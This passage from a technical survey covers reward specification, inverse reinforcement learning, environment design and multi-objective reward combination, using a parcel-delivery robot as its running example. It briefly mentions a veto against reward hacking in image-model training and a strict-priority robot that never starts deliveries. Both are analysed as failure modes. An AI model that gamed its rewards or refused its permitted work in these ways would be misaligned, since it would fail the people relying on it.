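Until someone finds out why the garden proxy disagrees, the cautious choice is to deliver parcels by the long route. If 1.5 was a mistake and the true w is 0.75, this wastes 3.25 minutes per delivery. If the 5 metres on the short route are planted and each counts as 20 minutes, the short route counts as 105 minutes, against 12 for the long one. Caution is clearly better for a few deliveries, but over a thousand it could waste 54 hours, and a robot that is cautious about everything may never start a delivery.

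A question takes the designer's time, and a vague one may not settle much. "Did you mean 1.5?" would reveal a mistake but wouldn't distinguish between the beds and the owner. Stopping to ask is also impractical during some tasks, such as when a car is already in a junction.

Separate objectives, with w = 0.75 for the campus and the park and 1.5 for the garden, give the right route at all three sites. This is the correct solution if the owners want different things and the robot can identify whose garden it is in. Two owners who share a garden need a compromise or a priority order instead. Multi-task inverse reinforcement learning, which Krasheninnikov and colleagues discuss as related work, is designed to recover a reward function for each person when nobody has recorded who gave which demonstration.

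But separate objectives would fit the garden equally well if the designer had made a mistake there, and the robot would have no evidence to correct it. Each objective also has less evidence behind it, because the robot can no longer use what the designer wrote for the park to learn about the garden. At a fourth site, the robot has two weights and cannot choose between them until it learns whether the difference came from the ground or from the owner.

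## Choosing the environments that reveal what the designer wants

After the campus and the park, the weight on grass, w, could still be anywhere between 0.5 and 1, and the designer has time to look at one more site. Suppose that site has two routes, one that takes 3 minutes and crosses 10 metres of grass, and one that takes 10 minutes and crosses none. The routes are equally good when w = 0.7. If she prefers the faster route, w is between 0.5 and 0.7, and if she prefers the slower one, it is between 0.7 and 1.

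At another site, the choice is between a 4-minute route with 3 metres of grass and a 10-minute route with none. The two routes are equally good at w = 2, so the 4-minute route is better for every weight from 0.5 to 1. The robot can already predict which one she will choose, so it would learn nothing from her demonstration there, even if she repeated it a hundred times.

### What one environment can't reveal

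The campus has no flower beds, so any linear inequality that the designer's choices there place on the weights has a coefficient of zero for w_bed.

Larian and colleagues prove a general version of this. The span of the feature differences between all pairs of possible trips in an environment is everything that scaling and adding those differences can produce. If a new environment has a feature difference outside that span, some wrong reward function is consistent with all the feedback anyone could give in the original environment but misranks two trips in the new one. The proof constructs such a function by adding to the true weights a multiple of the part of the new difference that is at right angles to the span. This changes no comparison in the original environment, but a large enough multiple reverses one in the new environment. For a designer who has seen only the campus, the addition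 could be any change to w_bed.

Larian and colleagues give an example with two small grids of white and grey cells in different layouts. Every reward function that fits the best policy in grid A also fits the best policy in grid B, so a designer who teaches in A gets a reward that works in both. The reverse is not true, so a designer who teaches only in B may get a reward that fails in A. They also computed the feasible sets of reward functions for 200 random layouts. Some were thin wedges, and others, typically from layouts with more grey cells, were much larger.

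### Harmless and harmful ambiguity

Some of the remaining ambiguity doesn't matter. Doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best, and neither does potential-based shaping, which adds a bonus of γh(s′) − h(s), under any dynamics.

Other changes are harmless only under the dynamics the designer has seen. Suppose a robot at a fork reaches the front gate by turning left and the side gate by turning right. Let h be 10 at the front gate and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 1. The robot earns 10 for turning left and loses 10 when it leaves the front gate, so the bonus cancels out.

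Suppose someone stores the same bonus as a table of states and actions, with 10 for turning left at the fork and −10 for leaving the front gate. This changes nothing at the current site. But at a site where each turn leads to the other gate, a robot that turns left ends up with 10 and a robot that turns right ends up with −10, so the table favours turning left by 20, whatever the designer wants.

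Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out how many such tables fit one person's behaviour. They assume that the person maximises reward plus λ times the randomness (entropy) of her choices, which makes better actions more likely but never certain. If π(a | s) is the probability that she takes action a in state s, then the reward

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

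produces exactly that behaviour for any function v of the state. With 20 states and four actions there are 80 rewards to find, but the policy supplies only 60 independent numbers, so 20 remain free. The terms in v are a shaping bonus averaged over the transition probabilities T. Because T is built into the table, the table can fail when the dynamics change.

### When two environments are enough

If the person has the same reward in two environments, her behaviour in each must fit that formula, with its own function v. Cao and colleagues prove that this determines the reward up to a constant if the environments differ enough. Their condition is that the equation

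v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ T₁(s′ | s, a) v₁(s′) = v₂(s) − γ₂ Σ T₂(s′ | s, a) v₂(s′)

can hold for every state and action only if v₁ or v₂ is constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a more intuitive reading: identification fails if one shaping bonus in one environment and a different bonus in the other can produce the same table of rewards.

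Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a test that a computer can run. For each action, they put the matrices I − γ₁T₁ and I − γ₂T₂ side by side, then stack the results for all the actions. With n states, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the stacked matrix has rank 2n − 1. For 20 states and four actions, the matrix has 80 rows and 40 columns, and its rank must be 39. A designer who knows the dynamics can check this before collecting demonstrations. Small errors in the transition probabilities can change the rank, so Rolland and colleagues derive a separate condition for estimated probabilities.

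The leftover constant in the reward is harmless if the task runs forever, as these proofs assume. But a parcel robot whose episodes end at the door would delay its arrival if it received an extra point every minute.

Two discount factors in a single environment can also identify the reward, because changing how much later rewards count helps separate immediate rewards from future ones. This works only if the actions lead to sufficiently different places, and it is hard to arrange with people because nobody can set a person's discount factor.

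Some rewards can't be identified however many experts the robot watches. Rolland and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the state includes something that changes on its own, such as the weather. A reward for rain has no effect on the choices of someone who can't make it rain, and an error in that reward usually does no harm because the robot can't make it rain either. But if the learned reward wrongly favours wet lawns, a robot moved to a garden where it can turn on the sprinkler may water the lawn when nobody wants it to. Rolland and colleagues also give conditions under which behaviour in two environments is enough to train an optimal agent in a third, even though the reward isn't identifiable.

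These results rely on exact choice probabilities, which carry far more information than a single best choice. Suppose a person on the campus takes the long route on 73% of trips, and λ is 1. The logarithm of the odds is about 1, so the long route is better by 1 minute, and 4 + 10w − 9 = 1 gives w = 0.6. If λ were 2, the same 73% would give w = 0.7. If she instead always takes the better route, and that is the long one, the robot learns only that w is above 0.5.

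Observing an expert in several environments can distinguish reward functions that a single environment cannot. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers an expert who always behaves optimally and a learner that chooses the environments in which it observes the expert. If the learner can choose any environment, a small number are enough to make these distinctions. If the choice is restricted, a simple greedy algorithm reveals nearly as much about the reward function as possible with a fixed number of environments.

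### Rewards that depend only on the state

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) tries to remove the shaping terms during learning. It trains a policy to imitate an expert while a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the policy's steps from the expert's. The discriminator scores each step with

f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

and the designer keeps g as the reward and discards h. Since g depends only on the state, it can't give a bonus for turning left, so it can't reproduce the faulty table from the fork. Rolland and colleagues note a further advantage: if the true reward depends only on the state, a single expert can be enough to identify it, under the same condition as for two discount factors.

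The drawback of making g depend only on the state is that many true rewards depend on actions. A passenger may object to hard braking wherever the car is. In Abel and colleagues' example with two rooms and two buttons, no reward that depends only on the room is correct in both environments. Recording the last action in the state would let g penalise braking, but it would also let g reward turning left.

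The form of the reward doesn't make up for a lack of variety in the training data. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave AIRL 50 expert trajectories from a single maze. Policies trained on the resulting reward scored only 52 in new mazes, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is the expert. More trajectories from the same maze brought no significant improvement. Kleine Buening and colleagues also found AIRL's training unstable, so the low score may be partly due to the algorithm.

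### Proposing the next environment

Assisted reward design, the method that He and Dragan proposed, starts from the same belief over weights as inverse reward design but uses it to decide what to show the designer. In each round, the program

1. draws a set of candidate environments at random;
2. estimates how much the designer's answer in each would reduce the uncertainty (entropy) of its belief;
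3. shows her the environment with the largest expected reduction, along with what her current reward would do there;
4. updates its belief from the reward she writes in response.

If w is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 1 and the designer makes no mistakes, a site that splits the range at 0.7 provides 0.97 bits of information about w. A split at 0.75 provides 1 bit, the maximum for two routes, and a split at 2 provides none because 2 is outside the range. If the designer adds a feature, such as flower beds, the program recalculates its belief using all her earlier rewards.

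He and Dragan tested this on a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane around other cars and traffic cones, using a reward with six features. In tests with simulated designers and six different starting scenes, their method led to significantly lower regret than choosing scenes at random or choosing the most crowded ones. Crowded scenes were often a poor choice because the car already handled them under earlier rewards, whereas a nearly empty road with two other cars exposed a reward that made the car crash.

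He and Dragan then asked 14 robotics experts to design rewards over four rounds. There was no true reward to compare with, so He and Dragan counted how often the resulting car broke seven rules, such as not colliding and not leaving the road. Their method led to the fewest violations on average. It also found bad behaviour that the rules missed, such as a car that only just avoided a collision. The experts all came from He and Dragan's institution, and the task was simplified. The method also needs a lot of computation, because the program has to plan a route for every sampled set of weights in every candidate scene.

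Some uncertainty has little effect on behaviour, so reducing uncertainty isn't quite the right target. One site offers 3 minutes with 10 metres of grass or 10 minutes with none, and another offers 3 minutes with 1 metre or 3.7 minutes with none. Both split the range at 0.7 and give 0.97 bits, but a wrong choice is ten times worse at the site with more grass.

Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore choose the environment T that solves

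max over T of min over π of BR(T, π)

where BR, the Bayesian regret, is the regret of policy π averaged over the rewards the robot still considers possible. With w spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, the best single policy at the site with 10 metres of grass is the long route, and its average regret is 0.4 minutes. At the site with 1 metre it is 0.04 minutes, and at the site that splits at 2 it is zero. The robot would ask about the 10 metres. If the largest such regret falls to zero, the average of the remaining rewards gives the best policy in every environment in the set, so the robot can stop asking.

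In a grid maze with three goals and some lava, the program could move the walls but not the goals or the lava. It saw two expert trajectories in each maze it chose. After three mazes, it had located all three goals and every strip of lava. In a fixed maze, the expert only walked to the nearest goal, and randomly placed walls sometimes made the maze impossible to solve. The regret rule avoids impossible mazes because every policy does about equally badly in them.

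For larger problems, Kleine Buening and colleagues combined the rule with AIRL. Every method used 50 expert trajectories in total. The scores below are for environments not used in training. The last three tasks use simulated bodies, with changes to gravity and body shape.

| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | One environment | Copying the expert's actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 71 | 53 | 52 | 22 |
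| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 | −6 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 | −14 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 | 130 |

Choosing the environments carefully made a clear difference in the maze, where random environments were hardly better than a single one. For Hopper and HalfCheetah, random choice did about as well as careful choice, so most of the gain came from having several environments. On Swimmer, copying the expert beat every method that learned a reward, because changing the environment barely affected which actions worked.

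Larian and colleagues consider a teacher who already knows the true reward and wants to convey it with few examples. Their algorithm, Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching (HSCOT), lists every inequality that any feedback in any training environment could produce. It repeatedly picks the environment that adds the most new inequalities until it covers the whole list, then picks individual pieces of feedback within those environments the same way.

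HSCOT was tested on two families of 50 grid worlds, one with lava, with 10 worlds of each family held out. The learned rewards had zero regret in the held-out plain grids and nearly zero in the lava grids. Regret was higher for every kind of feedback when the same number of feedback items was spread at random. HSCOT needed only slightly fewer environments than random teaching. With demonstrations, it averaged 4.3 environments against 5.2 in the plain grids, and 5.5 against 7.1 in the lava grids. Its advantage must therefore come mostly from which environments and examples it picked.

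HSCOT needs the true reward to work out which trip is better in each comparison, so a designer who can't write that reward down can't run it. The methods of He and Dragan and of Kleine Buening and colleagues don't need the true reward, but both assume that one reward is right in every environment. If the garden's owner wants something different, a well-chosen question will only make the robot confident in the wrong weight sooner. Also, no method can propose an environment with a flower bed if none of its candidates has one.

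### Demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and stops

The designer must also decide what kind of feedback to give at each site. Larian and colleagues derive inequalities on the weights from four kinds of feedback and measure how much of the space of possible weights is consistent with each kind.

| Feedback | What the robot infers | Ambiguity left by five items | Ambiguity left by unlimited items |
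|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | This trip is at least as good as any other from the same start | least | third least |
| Comparison | This trip is at least as good as that one, wherever they start | second least | least |
| Correction | The changed trip is at least as good as the robot's, from the same start | third least | second least |
| Stop | Staying here is at least as good as carrying on | most | most |

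A demonstration is efficient because it rules out many alternatives at once, but it doesn't show which of two bad trips the designer prefers. If she only demonstrates trips along the paving, the robot can't tell whether she would prefer it to cross the lawn or the flower bed when the paving is blocked. Comparisons between trips can settle this, and with enough of them the robot can rank every possible trip.

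In Larian and colleagues' tests with up to 20 items, comparisons nearly caught up with demonstrations at around 15. Corrections and stops levelled off much earlier, because repeated ones tended to give the robot similar information. The tests used only one tiny grid and assumed that people never make mistakes. They also counted each demonstration or comparison as one item, although a demonstration may take much longer to give.

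The ranking of feedback types can change with the task. When Larian and colleagues spread feedback at random over the lava grids, stops worked better than comparisons. People stop a robot just before it enters lava, which is the most important thing for the reward to capture. Comparisons were less informative because two randomly chosen trips rarely differ in how much lava they cross.

*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) combines demonstrations, comparisons, stops and ratings into one estimate of the reward, using a separate model of how people give each type of feedback. In the model for stops, for example, a person becomes more likely to intervene as the robot's mistakes accumulate. In one grid world, demonstrations alone scored 95 out of 100, and a combination that included stops scored 100.

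Combining kinds of feedback helps partly because it provides more feedback in total. When Baur and colleagues held the total number of feedback items fixed, combinations matched or beat the best single kind on continuous control tasks. In the grid worlds, using only one informative kind was often better than combining several.

After learning the reward, the researchers also changed the dynamics and trained new policies on the same reward. In the grid worlds, where the change made actions less predictable, policies based on the combined feedback lost less performance than those based on any single kind of feedback.

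All of this feedback was synthetic, so the experimenters could corrupt it on purpose. Using all four kinds together, the robot kept at least 90% of its performance in two grid worlds when they corrupted only the comparisons, ratings or stops. When they corrupted the demonstrations, it kept only 38% in one and 50% in the other.

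## Combining several goals into one objective

The parcel robot's objective has so far been a weighted sum, in which each metre of grass counts as w minutes. The designer can narrow down w with well-chosen sites and questions, but only if a weighted sum describes what she wants. She might instead want a limit, such as an average of at most 5 metres of grass per trip, or a ranking, such as safety first and speed second. A change of site affects weighted sums, limits and rankings differently.

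### Weighted sums

To use a weighted sum, the designer must choose a weight for each goal. Suppose there are three ways to make a delivery, each scored from 0 to 10 on speed and on safety.

| Route | Speed | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Road | 10 | 0 |
| Footpath | 0 | 10 |
| Cycle track | 4 | 4 |

With a weight of w on speed and 1 − w on safety, the road scores 10w, the footpath scores 10(1 − w) and the cycle track scores 4 for any w. Either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so the road or the footpath always scores at least 5, and the cycle track never has the highest score. It is still Pareto-optimal, because neither alternative beats it on both goals, and many people would choose it. If better paving raised its speed and safety scores to 6 each, it would have the highest score for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

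Whether this is a flaw depends on what the designer cares about. A robot that alternates between the road and the footpath averages 5 on both goals, which is better than the cycle track's 4 on both. But if she considers a trip only as good as its lower score, every trip by road or footpath is worth 0 and every trip by cycle track is worth 4. Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew (2025), in *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish between applying such a formula to the average scores, which favours alternating, and applying it to each trip and averaging the results, which favours the cycle track. The two methods give the same answer for a weighted sum, but with most other formulas the designer has to specify which she means.

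The main advantage of a weighted sum is that it trades one goal against another at the same rate at every site. However, that rate can produce very different priorities at different sites.

### Unchanged weights, changed priorities

Suppose the robot minimises its travel time in minutes plus a penalty of 2 for every time it passes within a metre of a person. In a quiet garden, the routes differ by at most one close pass but by up to ten minutes, so time decides nearly every choice. On the campus between lectures, they may differ by 20 close passes, which add as much to the total as 40 minutes of travel, and the robot takes long detours around people. This is correct if a close pass is as bad as a 2-minute delay. But if the designer chose the 2 because it made the robot quick in the garden with an acceptable number of close passes, she has no reason to expect the same balance on the campus.

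The relative weight of the goals can also change by accident. If the robot adds the penalty each time its sensor detects someone nearby, a new sensor that takes twice as many readings per second doubles the total penalty for the same pass. The total also rises where people walk slowly, because each pass lasts longer.

A common remedy is to normalise each term before adding it, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation σ:

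z = (x − mean) / σ

Normalising the terms makes them vary by similar amounts, so the weights control how much each goal influences the choice. But if the designer normalises separately at each site, the exchange rate between the goals is no longer fixed. With equal weights, the delay in minutes that the robot accepts to avoid one close pass is the standard deviation of the delay divided by the standard deviation of the number of close passes at that site.

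| Site | σ, minutes | σ, close passes | Delay accepted to avoid one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garden | 4 | 0.5 | 8 minutes |
| Campus | 4 | 8 | 0.5 minutes |

The robot would wait 8 minutes to avoid one person in an otherwise empty garden, but push through the crowd on the campus. Normalising hides whether the differences between routes are large enough to matter, and it magnifies the small differences in any term that hardly varies.

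She could calculate the means and standard deviations once, over the whole deployment range, and keep them fixed. This makes the exchange rate between terms constant again, but the objective is then just a weighted sum in different units, and each term's influence again varies by site. When the terms' spreads differ between sites, she can keep either the exchange rate or the influence constant, but not both.

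### Limits

A designer who can't say how many minutes a metre of grass is worth may still know how much damage is acceptable. A constrained Markov decision process lets her state that directly:

minimise average minutes, subject to average metres of grass ≤ d

She supplies the limit d, and the training algorithm finds an exchange rate that enforces it. The usual method adds the excess to the cost with a multiplier λ,

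average minutes + λ × (average metres − d)

and alternates between improving the policy and adjusting λ. It raises λ when the robot exceeds the limit and lowers it, though never below zero, when the robot has grass to spare.

Take the campus again (4 minutes over 10 metres of grass, or 9 minutes over none) and the park (6 minutes over 20 metres, or 26 minutes over none). With a limit of 5 metres at each site, the best policies are these:

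| Site | Trips by the short route | Average time | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campus | 50% | 6.5 min | 0.5 |
| Park | 25% | 21 min | 1 |

The same limit has produced two exchange rates between time and grass, because sparing a metre of grass takes an extra half minute on the campus and an extra minute in the park. Both policies are also random. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman note in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) that the best policy under a constraint may have to be random and may depend on where episodes start. Neither is true for an ordinary reward.

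The dependence on starting points matters when one limit covers several sites. If the 5-metre limit is an average over equal numbers of campus and park deliveries, the robot uses the whole allowance in the park, where it saves the most time. It crosses the grass on half its park trips and none of its campus trips. The time for one delivery to each site falls from 27.5 minutes to 25, but all the damage is in the park. The right route on the campus now depends on how often the robot visits the park.

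At some sites the robot can't meet the limit. Suppose there are only two routes and both exceed it. One crosses 8 metres of grass and takes an hour, and the other crosses 9 metres and takes 5 minutes. The constrained problem then has no solution. If the algorithm runs anyway, λ keeps rising until the robot takes the hour-long route to avoid one metre of grass. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* considers a version of the objective that ranks policies over the limit by how far they exceed it. When every policy exceeds the limit, this version optimises only the constrained goal, so time no longer counts. The designer can prevent this by capping λ. With a cap of 3, and leaving out the constant −3d, the quantity to be minimised is 60 + 24 = 84 for the hour-long route and 5 + 27 = 32 for the quick one, so the robot takes the quick one.

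### Strict priorities and rulebooks

A lexicographic objective compares policies on the most important goal first and uses the next goal only to break ties. The designer supplies an order instead of weights or limits. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) gives algorithms that provably converge to the best policy under such an order. Shakerinava and colleagues show that strict priorities arise when someone thinks an outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes an option worse than every safe one. No single number can represent these preferences, but an ordered pair of numbers can. Under a standard assumption about discounting, the resulting decision problem always has a deterministic policy that is best from every starting state, which a constrained problem may not have.

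Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at nuTonomy, a self-driving car developer, apply this idea to driving in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). Each rule is a function that measures how badly an outcome violates a requirement, with zero meaning full compliance. A rulebook ranks the rules by priority but may leave some pairs unranked. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-priority rule.

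In one example, a stationary obstacle partly blocks the lane, and the car has four possible paths. A 1 means the path violates the rule.

| Path | Blocked | Leaves the lane | Too close to the obstacle | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 | shortest |
| b | 0 | 0 | 1 | second shortest |
| c | 0 | 1 | 0 | second longest |
| d | 0 | 1 | 0 | longest |

Suppose that not being blocked has top priority, length has the lowest, and the two rules in between are unranked. The comparison then runs as follows:

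1. Path a is the only blocked one, so it is worse than the other three, even though it is the shortest.
2. Paths c and d tie on everything except length, so c is better than d.
3. Path b stays in the lane but passes too close, while c does the reverse. Since nobody has ranked those two rules, the rulebook doesn't settle the choice.

If the developer ranks lane keeping above clearance, the car takes b. If she ranks clearance above lane keeping, it takes c.

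Leaving some pairs of rules unranked is useful when a system has to work in many places. Censi and colleagues suggest a base rulebook of rules that hold everywhere, with each region adding its own. They prove that three kinds of change never reverse an existing strict preference: ranking an unranked pair, merging rules of equal rank (with a weighted sum, for example), and adding a new rule at the bottom. This guarantee doesn't cover adding a rule near the top, so a region that needs one may have to recheck the whole rulebook. Merging rules with a weighted sum also means the designer still has to choose some weights, which set how much of one rule's violation offsets another's.

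Rulebooks have no infeasible cases. If every option breaks a rule, the car takes the one that breaks it least, so the violation functions need to measure how badly an option breaks a rule. For example, a speed rule that records how long the car was above the limit is more useful than one that records only whether it was.

Strict priorities can still give disturbing results. In one of Censi and colleagues' planning experiments, two vehicles suddenly appear ahead of the car, one in each lane, and it can't avoid hitting one of them. When all collisions count equally, the car swerves into the opposite lane, where it has more room to brake and hits at a lower speed. When collisions that are its own fault have higher priority, it stays in its lane and hits the vehicle there at a higher speed, because no reduction in impact speed can outweigh the higher priority.

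The usual objection to a strict order is that the top goal can stop the system from doing anything. Suppose a robot injures nobody while it waits at the gate, but each delivery has a one-in-a-million chance of injuring someone. If the top goal is to minimise the chance of injury, the robot never leaves the gate. Even when it has to move, two routes almost never have exactly the same estimated risk, so speed hardly ever affects its choice. Shakerinava and colleagues limit lexicographic objectives to goals that can't be traded off, and they say such goals may be uncommon in practice.

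Censi and colleagues partly avoid this because many of their violation functions are zero over a wide range. A path 2 metres from an obstacle ties with one 5 metres away if both are beyond the clearance threshold. But the ties disappear if a rule measures the probability of a violation, as it might when it is uncertain where a pedestrian will step.

Another fix is to allow slack, so that policies within a margin ε of the best one count as tied on the top goal. In *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a simulated agent had to reach a goal, but avoiding obstacles took priority. Larger values of ε made it worse at avoiding obstacles and better at reaching the goal. The designer therefore still has to choose a value for ε, and it may not suit every site. With a slack of two in a million, the parcel robot delivers where the risk is one in a million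 but stays at the gate where it is three in a million.

Slack is measured from the best policy available, so some policy always satisfies it, which a fixed limit does not guarantee. A designer can also set a fixed threshold for the top goal and stop improving performance on that goal once the policy reaches the threshold. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the Bellman optimality equation then fails. Standard Q-learning uses that equation to calculate the value of an action from the value of the next state, so versions of it for thresholded goals are no longer guaranteed to find the best policy.

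Ranking the task first avoids freezing entirely. *Bounded Robustness in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives* (2022) ranks performance on the original task first and robustness second. It enforces this order with a Lagrange multiplier that adds to the task's weight, so even a strict priority becomes a weighted sum with adjustable weights during training.

### What one reward cannot express

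Could a sufficiently clever reward function reproduce these limits and priorities? *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* proves that it usually can't, if the reward depends only on the current state and action. The reward has to rank all policies the way the task does, since training rarely finds the very best one. If any reward achieves this for a task built from several component rewards, then some weighted sum of the components also achieves it. Tasks that don't amount to a weighted sum are therefore out of reach:

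- strict priorities;
- maximising whichever goal is doing worst;
- meeting as many thresholds as possible;
- maximising one goal subject to a minimum on another.

The exceptions are trivial cases, such as a threshold that every policy meets.

Some ways of combining goals cannot be expressed as an ordinary reward. Suppose each action earns a point for either speed or safety, and the objective is to maximise the lower of the two totals. The right action is the one that adds to the lower total, so it depends on the past. But an ordinary reward can always be maximised by a policy that ignores the past.

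The paper's second theorem concerns attitudes to risk. Suppose one policy always earns 5, and another earns 11 half the time and 0 otherwise. The gamble has the higher average, 5.5. A cautious designer might value a return G at √G, which makes the sure thing worth 2.24 and the gamble 1.66 on average. But no reward function has √G as its return on every trajectory. If two reward functions rank all trajectories the same way and γ is at least 0.5, their returns satisfy

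G₁ = b × G₂ + a, with b > 0

so they also agree about every gamble. The proof considers every conceivable sequence of states and actions. In one particular environment many sequences are impossible, and a designer who knows it in detail can sometimes construct a suitable reward, but that reward would no longer produce the same behaviour elsewhere.

A designer can get around the second theorem by adding to the state. If the state records the running total, episodes end, and γ is 1, she can give a reward of √G at the end of each episode. This doesn't work for a limit on an average, because the average can't be calculated from a single episode.

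### One agent for many weightings

Instead of settling on weights before training, a designer can train an agent that takes them as an input. Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel (2026), in *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, do this without collecting any extra experience. They write the reward as

r = f(ψ, c₁, …, cₖ)

where the c's are measured components, such as speed and energy used, and ψ is the list of weights. Training repeats three steps:

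1. The agent acts under its usual weights and stores each component separately.
2. For each stored step that it learns from, it uses its usual weights half the time and otherwise draws alternatives, for example by multiplying each weight by a random factor between a quarter and four.
3. It recalculates the reward under those weights and updates its policy, which receives the weights as an input.

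Nauman and colleagues mainly wanted to improve performance on the usual objective, and performance rose by about 10% on 23 simulated control tasks. A secondary benefit is the ability to change the weights afterwards, which they tested on three tasks by requesting different running speeds, standing heights and penalties on movement. The average score on these alternative objectives was 0.26 for an ordinary agent and 0.58 for the new one, which is close to the score of an agent that practised under all the objectives and had three times as much experience. Scores fell as the requested objective moved further from the usual one. A parcel robot that has practised with w = 0.7 may therefore do poorly at w = 5, because it has little experience of the routes that are best at w = 5.

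They also measured how often two rewards conflicted, meaning that their updates to the learner's value estimates had a negative dot product. This happened 51% of the time under ordinary training but only 7% when the agent learned from both rewards and was told which one applied. Removing that information made performance worse. Surprisingly, the alternative rewards that conflicted most with the usual one tended to help it most, although this correlation (0.51) comes from only eight related tasks.

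An agent like this could use different weights in different environments. Teoh and colleagues trained such agents on a simulated one-legged robot, the Hopper, while varying its physics. They looked for the weights that scored highest under the standard Hopper reward, which combines speed, effort and not falling. On normal ground, the best agent put more weight on speed and leaned forward. On slippery ground, it balanced speed against keeping its torso high. When the robot's body was also unbalanced and its joints poorly damped, staying upright and moving gently worked best. Several of these agents clearly outscored one trained only on the standard reward.

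Teoh and colleagues conclude that there may be no universal formula for combining the goals. But they measured success by the standard reward in every environment, so their experiment shows only that an imperfect learner can do better on a fixed objective by training on different ones. They also found the best weights by testing in each environment, which a robot can't do before it reaches a new site. Learning all the trade-offs in all the environments is hard. On a scale where 1 means that an agent offers the full range of the best trade-offs available, the top algorithm scored 0.66 in a simple lunar-landing task, 0.56 on the Hopper and 0.07 in Super Mario Bros.

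### Several graders for one language model

Language model developers often train on several rewards at once, such as rewards for correctness, format and length. Each prompt acts as a small environment, and a reward that is easy to earn on one prompt can be nearly impossible to earn on another. A popular algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of responses to each prompt, adds up each response's rewards, and normalises the totals within the group.

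*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) points out that adding rewards before normalising them discards information. If there are two possible rewards and one of two responses earns neither, the normalised scores are −0.71 and 0.71 whether the other response earns one reward or both. The paper's method normalises each reward separately and then adds the results, which gives −1.41 and 1.41 when the other response earns both. On tool-calling tasks, this raised a small model's average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8%.

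Normalising also lets the exchange rates between goals vary, as in the garden and on the campus. In a group of 16 responses, a correct answer is worth about twice as much after normalising when only one response is correct as when half are.

In their mathematics experiments, the models earned one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens (word fragments), and the two goals conflicted directly. Within about 100 training steps, a small model had learned to keep its answers short, but its accuracy had dropped. The results below are for a 7-billion-parameter model on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition.

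| Training | Correct | Over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| Add, then normalise | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| Normalise, then add | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Add, then normalise; length counts only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Normalise, then add; length counts only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Reducing the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often responses exceeded the limit; only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. One likely reason is that every response to a hard question may be wrong. The responses then differ only in length, so if the rewards are added before dividing by their standard deviation, the division cancels the weight on length completely. Rewarding brevity only when the answer is correct removes this problem and gives accuracy priority without requiring a strict ranking of all the goals.

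The AIME set has only 30 problems, so a gap of 3 percentage points is less than one problem. Across three models and five benchmarks, responses stayed within the limit more often in all 15 comparisons when normalisation came first, but accuracy was slightly lower in four.

Other teams report similar conflicts between rewards. *Two is better than one* (2026) found that when two rewards were summed without normalisation, one affected the update about ten times as much as the other, leaving the weaker one with almost no influence. In *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), training an image generator on only faithfulness to the prompt or only human preference made it worse at the other. Training on both, with each reward normalised separately, improved faithfulness by 10.5% and the preference score by 3.5%, so the two goals conflicted less than the single-reward results suggested.

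An easy reward can also weaken the effect of a hard one. *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026) describes how models master a format reward early, after which it dilutes the reward for accuracy. It too proposes normalising each reward separately, but this can't fully solve the problem. If 15 of 16 responses have the right format, normalising gives the one failure a score of −3.9, a large penalty for what may be a trivial mistake.

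Normalised rewards can still cancel out. A response that scores +1 for accuracy and −1 for length gets a total of zero, and the model learns nothing from it. *GD$^2$PO* (2026) addresses this by concentrating training on responses that score well on every reward. This gives a clearer signal but sets aside the responses on which the goals conflict, so the model may learn little about which goal should take priority.

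Somebody has to decide which goals take priority, and the answer can differ from task to task. In one example from *ORPG* (2026), helpfulness and safety may have equal standing, while correctness should come before saving computation. The method resolves conflicts between updates according to such priorities. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) combines separate normalisation with prompt-dependent gates and a veto against reward hacking. Its designers still have to specify when each gate opens and what triggers the veto for every kind of prompt the model will receive.

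## Combining behaviours that were learned for separate objectives

A designer can also combine goals after training by reusing what separate policies have learned. *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2018) points out that retraining for every new mix of rewards is slow and costly on real robots. For example, a designer who has one policy that is good at speed and another that is good at keeping off the grass may want a policy that does both without further training.

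Most attempts start from action values. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. When the combined reward is a sum of two rewards, a simple but potentially flawed approach is to add the two sets of action values and choose the action with the highest total.

### An agent that waits for ever

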